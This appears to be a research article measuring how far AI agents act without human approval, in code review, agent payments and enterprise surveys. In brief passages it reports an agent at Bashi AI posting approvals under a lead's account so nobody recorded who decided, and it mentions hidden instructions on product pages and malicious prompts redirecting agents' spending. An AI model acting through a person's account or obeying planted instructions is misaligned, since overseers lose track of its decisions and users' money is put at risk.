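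A small tracker points the other way. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) reported that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer between 7 May and 5 June 2026. Between 16 July and 14 August, Amplifying put the figure at 54.5% of 268. The 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives:

- Spring: 44.3% ± 6.4 points
- Summer: 54.5% ± 6.0 points
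- Difference: 10.2 ± 8.8 points

The rise could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points, assuming the samples are random and comparable. Amplifying changed the mix of agents between the two periods. For the summer, it added ZCode, which had a human reviewer in only 13.3% of its sampled pull requests. The reviewed share fell for Cursor but rose for Claude Code. Amplifying also describes the tracker as a preview whose numbers can change, so the two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

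The best evidence on how closely people review code comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question AI developers, who would have to explain without AI assistance what they and their agents have built. To see whether human attention was declining, they analysed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI use, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

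People kept reviewing most pull requests. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those with no detected AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detected AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, which suggests it came from a few very productive people.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The researchers chose these accounts by volume, not by evidence of AI use. People reviewed about half of the accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% by 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so part of the overall decline came from a change in the mix of projects.

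Human review comments per 1,000 lines of code also fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of their initial level for pull requests with detected AI and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor with signs of AI use submitted about three times as much code. Combined with the 36% comment rate, this increase suggests that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments in total as before, spread over three times as much code.

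Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention. Longer pull requests could explain some of the decline. DX reports that the median pull request at its client companies grew from 44 to 72 lines in the year to June 2026. A reviewer who left two comments on a pull request of each length would leave 39% fewer comments per line on the longer one, without paying any less attention to it as a whole. Automated reviewers may also have caught small problems that people used to point out.

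The fall among pull requests with no detected AI is hard to interpret, because many of them probably contained AI-written code. The researchers could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end and call this a minimum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because more pull requests can get some human review while each line gets less attention. They also fit the decline in comments that Yu and colleagues found among repeat reviewers.

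### What a review record can hide

A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A developer working alone might read every line, run the program and revise it before opening the pull request. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so this developer would have no approval on record. The reasons for a decision can also go unrecorded. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found no visible reason for the rejection in a third of them.

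A recorded review also doesn't prove that anyone read the code. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second "Looks Good To Me" and a thorough review look identical in their data, so researchers can't detect approval fatigue from such records. At Bashi AI, an agent checked colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead. The lead had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded who made which.

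Even an engineer who personally decides whether to approve a change may rely on an agent's reading of it. One engineer at Bashi AI had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked their findings and decided what to post. The engineer reported usually reading "a good part of the diff" (the list of changed lines), "but not every line". Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. This would show that a person had approved the change, but not how much of it they had read.

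## What happened when companies removed the human reviewer?

Several companies now let AI approve code changes that it rates as low-risk, and those that publish results report few or no reverts (later changes that undo a merged one). But the companies chose these changes because they were unlikely to cause trouble, so the results don't show that human review is unnecessary in general. Amazon reportedly required more review for its most important systems after a series of outages in early 2026.

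### Vercel's trial

The most detailed account is Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from April 2026. Vercel, a web-hosting company, keeps its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards in one shared codebase, which receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to have to approve each one. Vercel found that 52% of those approvals came without a comment, and that people had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. It concluded that mandatory review was "theater", although a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting.

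A language model now reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high-risk and still need a person's approval. Styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off count as low-risk. Whatever label the model gives, a person must approve any change to 100 or more files or to certain protected folders. The model labels 92% of security changes as high-risk, and these two rules may catch some of the 8% it misses.

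Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The model labelled every pull request, but people still approved them all. Vercel spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions.
2. Vercel's agent posted the label and the reasons for it on each pull request, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. The agent approved low-risk pull requests, which could then merge without a human reviewer. Authors could still ask for a review.

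Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if reverts exceeded 5.1% of pull requests, three times the usual 1.7%. It would do the same if *rollbacks*, which return the live site to an earlier version, exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the engineers came to oppose the trial.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review, and two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed anyway.

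A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. When none of *n* changes fails, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is:

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (671 + 3.84) ≈ 0.6%

Here *z* is 1.96. The true revert rate for such changes could therefore be as high as about one in 175. The same method gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the reviewed group, which overlaps the first range. If review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 pull requests, both would land in the reviewed group 19% of the time. So the trial gives no good reason to think skipping review was safer, and Vercel says only that skipping review made no measurable difference.

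The two groups also weren't randomly assigned, because authors chose whether to ask for a review and may have asked when they were less sure of their work. Randomly assigning low-risk changes to review or no review would fix this, but reverts are so rare that the trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, it would need roughly 5,800 pull requests in each group, which is more than six months of Vercel's traffic.

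The stopping rule for reverts was loose because it was based on the usual rate of 1.7%, which covered all pull requests, including high-risk ones. A limit of 5.1%, three times that rate, would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes. At the reviewed group's rate, two or three would be expected. A limit based on low-risk changes alone would have given an earlier warning.

It is also unclear how the 58% in the title relates to the trial. The 671 unreviewed pull requests were 57% of the low-risk ones. If the 261 high-risk pull requests that Vercel mentions came from the same period, the unreviewed ones were 46% of all pull requests. The 58% could be a later figure.

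During the trial, one change caused an incident and was rolled back. It altered how the site redirects visitors, and the model had labelled it high-risk, but a person approved it. One case isn't enough to tell how often reviewers miss such problems. Vercel has better evidence that reviewers became more useful once they had less to review. Their workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, the agent's warnings on those pull requests may have prompted some of the concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny also barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

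### Intercom and Ona

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, relied more on agents to write code but less on AI to approve it. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, also from April 2026, agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and over 19% are approved without a human reviewer. Separate agents check whether each change matches its description, has correct logic and is safe. The system does not approve large changes, which encourages engineers to split their work into smaller pieces.

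In a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved pull requests, Intercom reverted none. The 95% Wilson upper bound for 0 reverts in 100 pull requests is 3.7%, so the pilot alone couldn't rule out a revert rate twice as high as Vercel's usual one. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, Intercom's system approved another 497 pull requests, all written by Claude, but Intercom doesn't report how many of them were reverted.

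It gives these revert rates instead:

| Part of the product | Code written by AI | Code written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (servers and data) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

These rates compare code by who wrote it, although Intercom presents them as results for code that its automated pipeline approved. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and AI approves 19%, people still approve about four in five of the agents' changes, so the low rates could reflect human review as much as AI review.

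The comparison also has a *selection effect*, because people and agents probably don't write the same kinds of code. When agents write nearly everything, the changes left to people may be unusually hard. Suppose that developers revert 0.4% of simple changes and 8% of difficult ones, whoever wrote them. If 2% of agents' changes and 65% of people's are difficult, the revert rates are about 0.55% for agents and 5.3% for people. A difference in difficulty alone could therefore produce almost exactly Intercom's backend figures.

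Intercom also points out that people had approved every past product change that caused an outage. If nearly all changes needed a person's approval at the time, this would be true no matter how good the reviewers were.

Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, lets AI approve low-risk code changes, but a person still clicks the merge button. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists six criteria a change must meet before AI can approve it. The change must have fewer than 1,000 changed lines and must not touch database migrations, login and permission logic, infrastructure settings, audit logs and monitoring, or the definitions that programs use to exchange data. Engineers can't classify their own changes.

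The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so automatic approval may not explain the whole gain. The number of merged pull requests roughly tripled in four weeks to 4,149, or about 96 for each of the 43 contributors. Ona's delegation share, measured by code changes, is still zero if each click counts as human approval.

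All three companies removed the human reviewer and say they still meet SOC 2, a widely used standard for auditing security controls, though they satisfy it in different ways. Vercel argues that such standards require a consistent, documented process, not review by a person. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding. At Ona, a person clicks to approve, and auditors can trace that approval.

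### Why sorted changes look safe

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a much larger programme. Meta's internal system, RADAR, had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The revert rate for changes that RADAR reviewed was a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth.

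RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude some code, such as code covered by US financial-reporting law. A risk model then predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language model checks the code for signs of danger. If an agent made the change by following a prepared set of instructions, those instructions must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. Approved changes from automated sources merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

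Sorting by risk can produce a large gap in incident rates even if review has no effect. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes would cause 60 and the other 9,000 would cause 40. The incident rates are 6% and 0.44%, a 13-fold difference from sorting alone. RADAR adds further filters, so a 50-fold difference is evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but not that its AI reviews them as well as a person would.

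When Meta widened eligibility from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, it saw no sign that safety had suffered. This evidence is more useful because it concerns changes that people would otherwise have reviewed. But Meta changed other parts of the system over the same period, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of widening eligibility.

### What reverts leave out

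A revert records that somebody noticed a problem soon enough to undo the change. Developers often fix a bug with another change instead, and they sometimes revert harmless changes as a precaution. Adams and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and add that their measures don't directly capture how easy the code will be to maintain.

Security flaws can stay hidden for much longer than a trial lasts, and developers can't revert a flaw they haven't found. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) checked 51 cases in which a second AI model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These cases come from one developer's logs, and the changes may have been unusually difficult, but the results suggest that a reviewer can approve many faulty changes before anything visibly breaks.

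Slow decay in code is also hard to detect from a revert rate, because a team could rewrite a lot of poor code without reverting a single pull request. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which code churn (roughly, how much code developers soon rewrite or delete) was 861% higher when teams used AI heavily. Faros AI sells tools that measure such things, and the figure concerns AI use in general, not the removal of reviewers.

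Reverts become a weaker measure when a team uses them to decide how little to review. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. If review has benefits that neither number captures, this approach will remove them without warning. One such benefit is understanding the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of it.

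The team's results also show why reports should give the number of reverts as well as the rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) reports that the team merged over twice as many pull requests in September as in June, and that the proportion it reverted dropped by over 40%. If a team went from 1,000 merges with 20 reverts to 2,000 merges with a revert rate 40% lower, it would have 24 reverts. Users would face more faulty changes even though each change was less likely to be faulty.

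*Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, by a developer at the consultancy Atomic Object, describes a client's team that made human review optional for all changes, with AI approval enough to merge. The team had agreed to keep asking people to review the riskiest changes, but under pressure to deliver it stopped within weeks. The AI was good at finding bugs, but the developers lost track of one another's work and had fewer chances to suggest improvements. The developer later found optional review more manageable on a smaller team whose members worked in the same place. Vercel's system requires a person's approval for high-risk changes rather than relying on an informal agreement.

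### Amazon's extra reviews

Amazon is the most prominent company reported to have tightened human review, though parts of the story are disputed. In early March 2026, its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was gone by the time managers met to discuss them.

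The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon denies introducing any such rule for engineers who use AI. It says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

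NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. All engineers working on those systems must get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. This is a return to more human approval, whatever share of the outages AI caused, and it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

An earlier dispute was over a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business that involved Kiro, its AI coding tool. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Even by Amazon's account, somebody had failed to set the limits of the tool's authority correctly, and closer code review might not have caught the mistake.

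None of these reports shows that Amazon had removed human reviewers before the outages, so the outages aren't evidence against Vercel's approach. The two policies are compatible, since Vercel still has people review high-risk changes and Amazon added reviews to its most critical systems.

The published record probably makes removing reviewers look safer than it is. Vercel, Ona and Anthropic all sell AI tools for reviewing code or running coding agents, and a company whose trial went badly has little reason to write about it. Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's response comes from leaked documents. Meta has less of a sales motive because it built RADAR for its own use. But it published its revert and incident rates only as ratios, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents its automatically approved changes caused.

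## How much money can agents spend on their own?

An agent's mistaken purchase can be harder to undo than a bad code change, because the buyer may not get their money back. Card networks say that agents still spend very little. Published totals rarely separate what agents bought on their own from what a person confirmed at checkout. Outsiders can count payments most easily on public blockchains, but most payments there are not purchases by agents.

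### Authorised, exercised and unattended spending

Suppose 1,000 users each allow a shopping agent to spend up to $500 a month, and the agents spend an average of $20 per user in a month. The users have authorized $500,000 of spending, and the agents have used $20,000 of it, or 4%. If users confirmed $15,000 of those purchases just before payment, the agents spent only $5,000 without confirmation.

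Each amount can change without the others. If the provider raises the default limit to $1,000, authorised spending doubles even if nobody buys more. If users stop confirming purchases, unattended spending rises from $5,000 to $20,000 while the other two amounts stay the same. The strict delegation share by value, which is calculated from unattended spending, then rises from 25% to 100%. Authorised spending shows how much money could be lost, since an attacker who took over one user's agent could spend that user's full $500 limit.

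Announcements often describe something weaker than any of these. In September 2025 Mastercard said that all its US cardholders would be "enabled" for its Agent Pay programme by the holiday season, but a cardholder who never connects an agent has not authorised any spending.

### How the payment schemes record consent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records consent in *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* gives the example of a user who wants limited-edition sneakers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

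1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay. They contain the user's limits and a key that identifies the agent.
2. The user reads the limits and signs the mandates on a screen run by ordinary, predictable code. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen.
3. When the sneakers go on sale, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the item and price.
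4. The agent prepares two *closed mandates* for this exact checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate against the user's limits, then gives the agent a credential for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate, its payment processor takes the money, and both return signed receipts.

The agent can't present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule is meant to stop it from buying several pairs on one permission.

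If the user is present, they see the final checkout and sign the closed mandates themselves. The signatures therefore show whether the user approved the specific purchase beforehand or gave the agent standing permission. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), AP2's payment mandate can also indicate to the wider payment system that an agent took part and in which mode.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the messages between an agent and a merchant at checkout. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains that the merchant's payment processor still takes the money and handles refunds. Visa and Mastercard use tokens, substitute card numbers that a network can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that controlling the transaction matters more than controlling the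 app where people shop.

The x402 protocol lets programs pay each other. For example, an agent can use it to buy a weather forecast from a data service. The service answers the agent's request with a price and the web's "Payment Required" code, 402. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company known as a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network fee. Payments are usually in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar.

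| Scheme | What the record shows | Who can see it | What an outsider would need to count unattended purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Whether the user signed the final purchase or only the limits | The companies handling the purchase | Those companies' totals |
| ACP | The agent's checkout with the merchant | The merchant and its processor | Their totals, plus a record of who confirmed |
| Visa and Mastercard | The token used to pay | The network and the companies handling the payment | The networks' totals, plus a record of who confirmed |
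| x402 | A signed authorisation from a digital wallet | Anyone | Proof of what controls the wallet |

None of these schemes by itself lets an outsider count purchases made with no person present. Companies that hold AP2's records could also overestimate the unattended share of AP2 purchases, because a user who is present can often use an ordinary checkout instead, which might leave no mandates. But an agent that uses a browser to enter a saved card number in an ordinary web shop may look just like a person, and none of the schemes would record it as an agent.

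### What payment companies report

Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents, as Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that agentic commerce would remain "very small" relative to Visa's business over the next four quarters. Yet Visa expects to double its nearly 50 live AI partners within months, so the number of partners is a poor measure of how much agents spend.

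In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. By those figures, the average agent-mediated purchase is worth half as much as the average online purchase. "Mediated" could include purchases that a person confirmed, so the share that agents made on their own may be far lower.

The largest count comes from China, where Alipay reported 120 million AI payments in one week of February 2026. At that pace, it would have reached 300 million in under three weeks, but in May TechNode Global put the total to date at 300 million, and Caijing's *支付宝 AI 支付获全球支付创新大奖* (2026) repeated that figure in September. The February week was therefore exceptional, and either growth slowed sharply afterwards or Alipay stopped updating the total.

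A person was probably present for many of these payments. In *Alipay wants more than a supporting role in the AI era*, Cheng describes a user who asks Alipay's assistant for milk tea coupons and gets the coupon, order and payment in one conversation. The user started the purchase and was present for it, even if the assistant chose the shop. Alipay's rival WeChat Pay asks for confirmation and a password before every payment its "AI card" makes. Under the strict definition, the delegation share of those payments is zero.

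Referrals are also easy to mistake for agents' purchases. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and news broke in March 2026 that it was closing the feature. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI found that users researched products there but didn't complete purchases, and only a few merchants were using the feature. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that most merchants with ChatGPT apps appear to send buyers to their own sites to pay. A person still completes the purchase in these cases, even though ChatGPT influences it.

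Low spending can have causes other than caution. Few people used Instant Checkout, which OpenAI offered as an easier way to buy through an AI system. They may have distrusted it, or they may have preferred the shop's own site.

Visa expects businesses' automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to catch on commercially. An invoice already names the payee and the amount, so an agent that pays it decides much less than one that shops. Most large firms don't seem to let agents pay at all, since nearly all the retail, wholesale and construction firms in PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) limited agents to looking things up.

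### Why most x402 payments don't count

Anyone can see x402 payments on a blockchain, so researchers have studied them closely. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total, on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. Base carries most x402 traffic.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer of its type, so counting these payments required a judgement. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that a known facilitator had relayed. Without that condition, they would have counted only slightly more payments, 140.3 million, but the total value would have been more than 17 times as high, at $772 million.

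They then had to separate real purchases from payments that people make to themselves. The usual signs of fake trading don't work well here. Real agents are also automated, also pay the same tiny price again and again, and also draw on wallets that one company has funded. Ling and colleagues instead followed the money and asked whether it ever left the group of wallets it came from:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
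|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a fully closed group (fictitious) | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group (internal) | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any linked group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025, and stopped within the same two seconds, account for about a fifth of all the payments. In another group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Such traffic is cheap to produce because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the total number of payments for about $356,000 in fees.

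Some of the internal payments may be genuine, because a company that runs wallets for many customers' agents could leave a similar pattern. The researchers therefore put genuine independent spending between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to sellers in the protocol's main public catalogue from wallets with no detected link to the seller. The upper figure counts all payments that the researchers couldn't show to be fictitious.

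A genuine purchase can still come from an ordinary script rather than an agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to find the share of payments made by agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A permissive test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, since a script tends to pay the same price repeatedly. A strict test also required months of activity and either a public registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller.

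By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge estimates that agents recently spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Nobody approves individual x402 payments, so this is the nearest thing to a direct estimate of unattended spending, though it covers only one protocol. Hodge acknowledges that the estimate could be too low, because an agent that always buys the same service at the same price would fail both tests.

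Visa's analysis with the data company Artemis, *Agentic payments from the ground up*, is less strict. It counts $15.0 million across 109.6 million x402 payments by 21 April 2026, after removing identified test traffic and self-dealing, but doesn't separate agents from scripts. Visa puts the average payment at "a fraction of a cent", but its totals work out to about 14 cents. The lower figure may describe a typical payment, with a few larger ones raising the average. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that a later update raised the total to $19 million and that about 4,000 wallets made 90% of the spending.

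Blockchain payments were hard to interpret even before agents used them. Visa's head of crypto warned that exchanging $100 of one stablecoin for another could appear as $200 of volume (Fortune, 2024). A rising x402 total is therefore poor evidence of growing delegation unless the same researchers apply the same filters each time.

### Older automated spending

Software was spending money unattended long before AI agents. Trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them, subscriptions charge a card every month, and advertisers set a budget and let software bid for each ad space. Advertising and share trading alone move far more money than the agent payments above.

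These systems leave different amounts of choice to the software. With a subscription, the customer has already chosen the seller, the product and usually the price. Bidding and trading programs choose what to buy, but from a narrow range of goods and towards a goal their owners can measure, such as clicks or profit. Somebody who asks a shopping agent for "a good present for my sister" lets it choose the product, shop and price, and there is no formula for judging whether it chose well. A Mastercard report, summarised by the trade site The Paypers, makes a similar distinction: in agentic commerce, people delegate the purchasing decision itself as well as the search for information.

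Sellers can try to influence an agent through the text on a product page, including with hidden instructions. A monthly subscription doesn't have this risk, so a new agent is best compared with automated systems that have similar freedom. An agent that pays approved invoices resembles a subscription, and its delegation share could reach 100% without much change in who decides what to buy.

### Spending caps

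Spending caps matter most where payments are too small to be worth a person's approval. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* calculates that confirming 2.89 million monthly x402 payments, at 5 to 15 seconds each, would take people 4,000 to 12,000 hours. For a one-cent purchase, the approver's time would be worth more than the product.

Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* promises payments without "manual confirmation for every small transaction", but with controls on the overall budget. WeChat Pay users move money into a separate balance for the AI card, so the agent can't reach their main account, and they also confirm each purchase. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

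A cap on each payment doesn't limit an agent's total spending. An agent limited to $1 per payment could still spend $1,000 by making 100,000 one-cent payments. Hodge warns that controls designed for people miss this kind of spending, because each payment is too small to trigger a check on value and there are too many payments for checks on volume to work as intended. A daily or monthly limit on total spending would catch it.

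Comparing a cap with actual spending is also useful. In the 1,000-user example, the $500 limit is 25 times what the agents spend in an average month. A $40 limit would still cover twice that amount and would cut the most a hijacked agent could spend by 92%. Providers could widen authority in steps by raising limits only as users come close to them. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, expects shoppers to widen agents' authority in steps too, as they gain confidence through use.

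Some shops restrict purchases by AI agents, even when shoppers would allow them. From 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement banned outside AI agents that buy autonomously for consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard Trends & Statistics*.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

Visa says it isn't obvious who should be held responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious prompt redirects its spending. It could be the user, the company that runs the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. Visa adds that the rules for disputing card payments assume one clear order, but agents may pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

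AP2's documentation lists accountability among the problems that prompted the protocol, but the specification covers only the evidence for disputes and leaves handling them to others. In the sneaker purchase, if the agent pays €260, it breaks the user's limit, and the companies checking the mandates should have refused the payment. The records would show which of them failed to. If the agent pays €240 for the wrong size, and the user never specified one, every signature is valid. The records would then help the shop show that the user had authorised such a purchase, but they wouldn't settle who should bear the loss.

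Signed records can also be wrong. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* cites research by Lan and colleagues showing that attackers can reuse AP2 mandates or apply them in the wrong context unless software ties each mandate to the circumstances in which it was created. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth protocol, and its researchers reported working attacks to the developers.

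The protections are weakest for x402. Owners can publicly register their agents' blockchain addresses, but Hodge found that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims. A seller or investigator may therefore be unable to find a person to hold responsible. Refunds are easier through ACP, where a payment processor can reverse a charge. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* proposes a way to add refunds to payments in dollar tokens. The sums at risk on x402 are small for now, so its users have had little reason to demand better protection.

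Some consumers and merchants already want clearer rules. In surveys for Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 28% of consumers wanted clear assignment of liability and 44% of merchants wanted strong protection against unauthorised transactions. Mastercard's report forecasts that at least three regulators in G20 countries will issue formal guidance on registering and monitoring agents by 2030. If agents' spending grows quickly before then, payment companies will have to settle many of these questions through their own rules. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes payment companies as already competing to decide what agents may do in payments between businesses.

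### The missing figures

Visa's October figures don't show how many purchases agents made, and Alipay's total doesn't show how many its users confirmed. Three sets of numbers would make it possible to measure delegated spending properly:

- **Purchases by mode:** the number and value of agents' purchases, split by whether a person approved the final checkout.
- **Unused authority:** the total of the limits that users have set, alongside what their agents spent.
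- **Mistakes:** refund and dispute rates for purchases that agents made alone and for those that people confirmed, compared for similar products and prices.

Payment networks and wallet companies are best placed to publish the first two. The third would need more care, because a user who never looks at an agent's purchases may not notice a bad one in time to dispute it.

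## What do surveys and outside inventories show?

Outsiders can study code merges and some payments directly, but for most other work they have to ask organisations what their agents are allowed to decide. In surveys from the second half of 2026, the share of organisations that let AI act without human approval ranges from 10% to 70%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. When two surveys asked about a similar action, they got similar answers.

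### Four surveys, four questions

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports the 70% figure. The 10% figure comes from the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026). Two surveys have results in between. One is by the accounting and consulting firm EY with Oxford Economics, and is summarised in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The other is by the news site VentureBeat, and is described in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), where "production changes" means changes to live systems.

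| Survey | Who answered | What their organisation does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Zorz, October | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Lets AI decide and do things that would have needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| VentureBeat, August | 140 self-selected readers and panel members | Allows some production changes on automated checks alone, or is building towards this within a year | 56% of those with agents |
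| EY and Oxford Economics, December | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Lets agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| TCS, November | 1,333 leaders at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Lets agents carry out decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas | 10% |

A retailer might have begun letting an agent issue refunds of up to $20 this year, while all its other agents still need approval before they act. It would count towards the 70%, because a person used to approve those refunds, but not towards the 10%, because only one department has delegated anything.

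The phrase "just 10% let AI act without human oversight" in TCS's headline omits the condition about multiple functions. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site Sostav.ru, also omits the condition from its headline but includes it in the text. Someone who read only the headlines could conclude that 90% of companies have a person approve every decision.

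The 70% also measures a change in delegation rather than how much is delegated. A bank that began letting software approve small loans ten years ago, and has delegated nothing more since, could truthfully answer no.

VentureBeat's 56% counts both current practice and plans. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed production changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building towards it. Among all 140 respondents, including those without agents, 27% already allowed it. Looking further ahead, 61% of leaders in Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) expected most agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people overseeing them.

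### Specific actions

Respondents to the EY survey were less likely to use agents for more consequential actions. While 83% used them for lower-risk internal work and 60% for customer-facing tasks, only 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. An agent that initiates a transaction may still need a person to release the money.

Zorz reports that roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work. This is close to VentureBeat's 27%, although that figure covers what organisations already do, not what they would be willing to do. The agreement suggests that surveys can give fairly consistent results when their questions specify the action.

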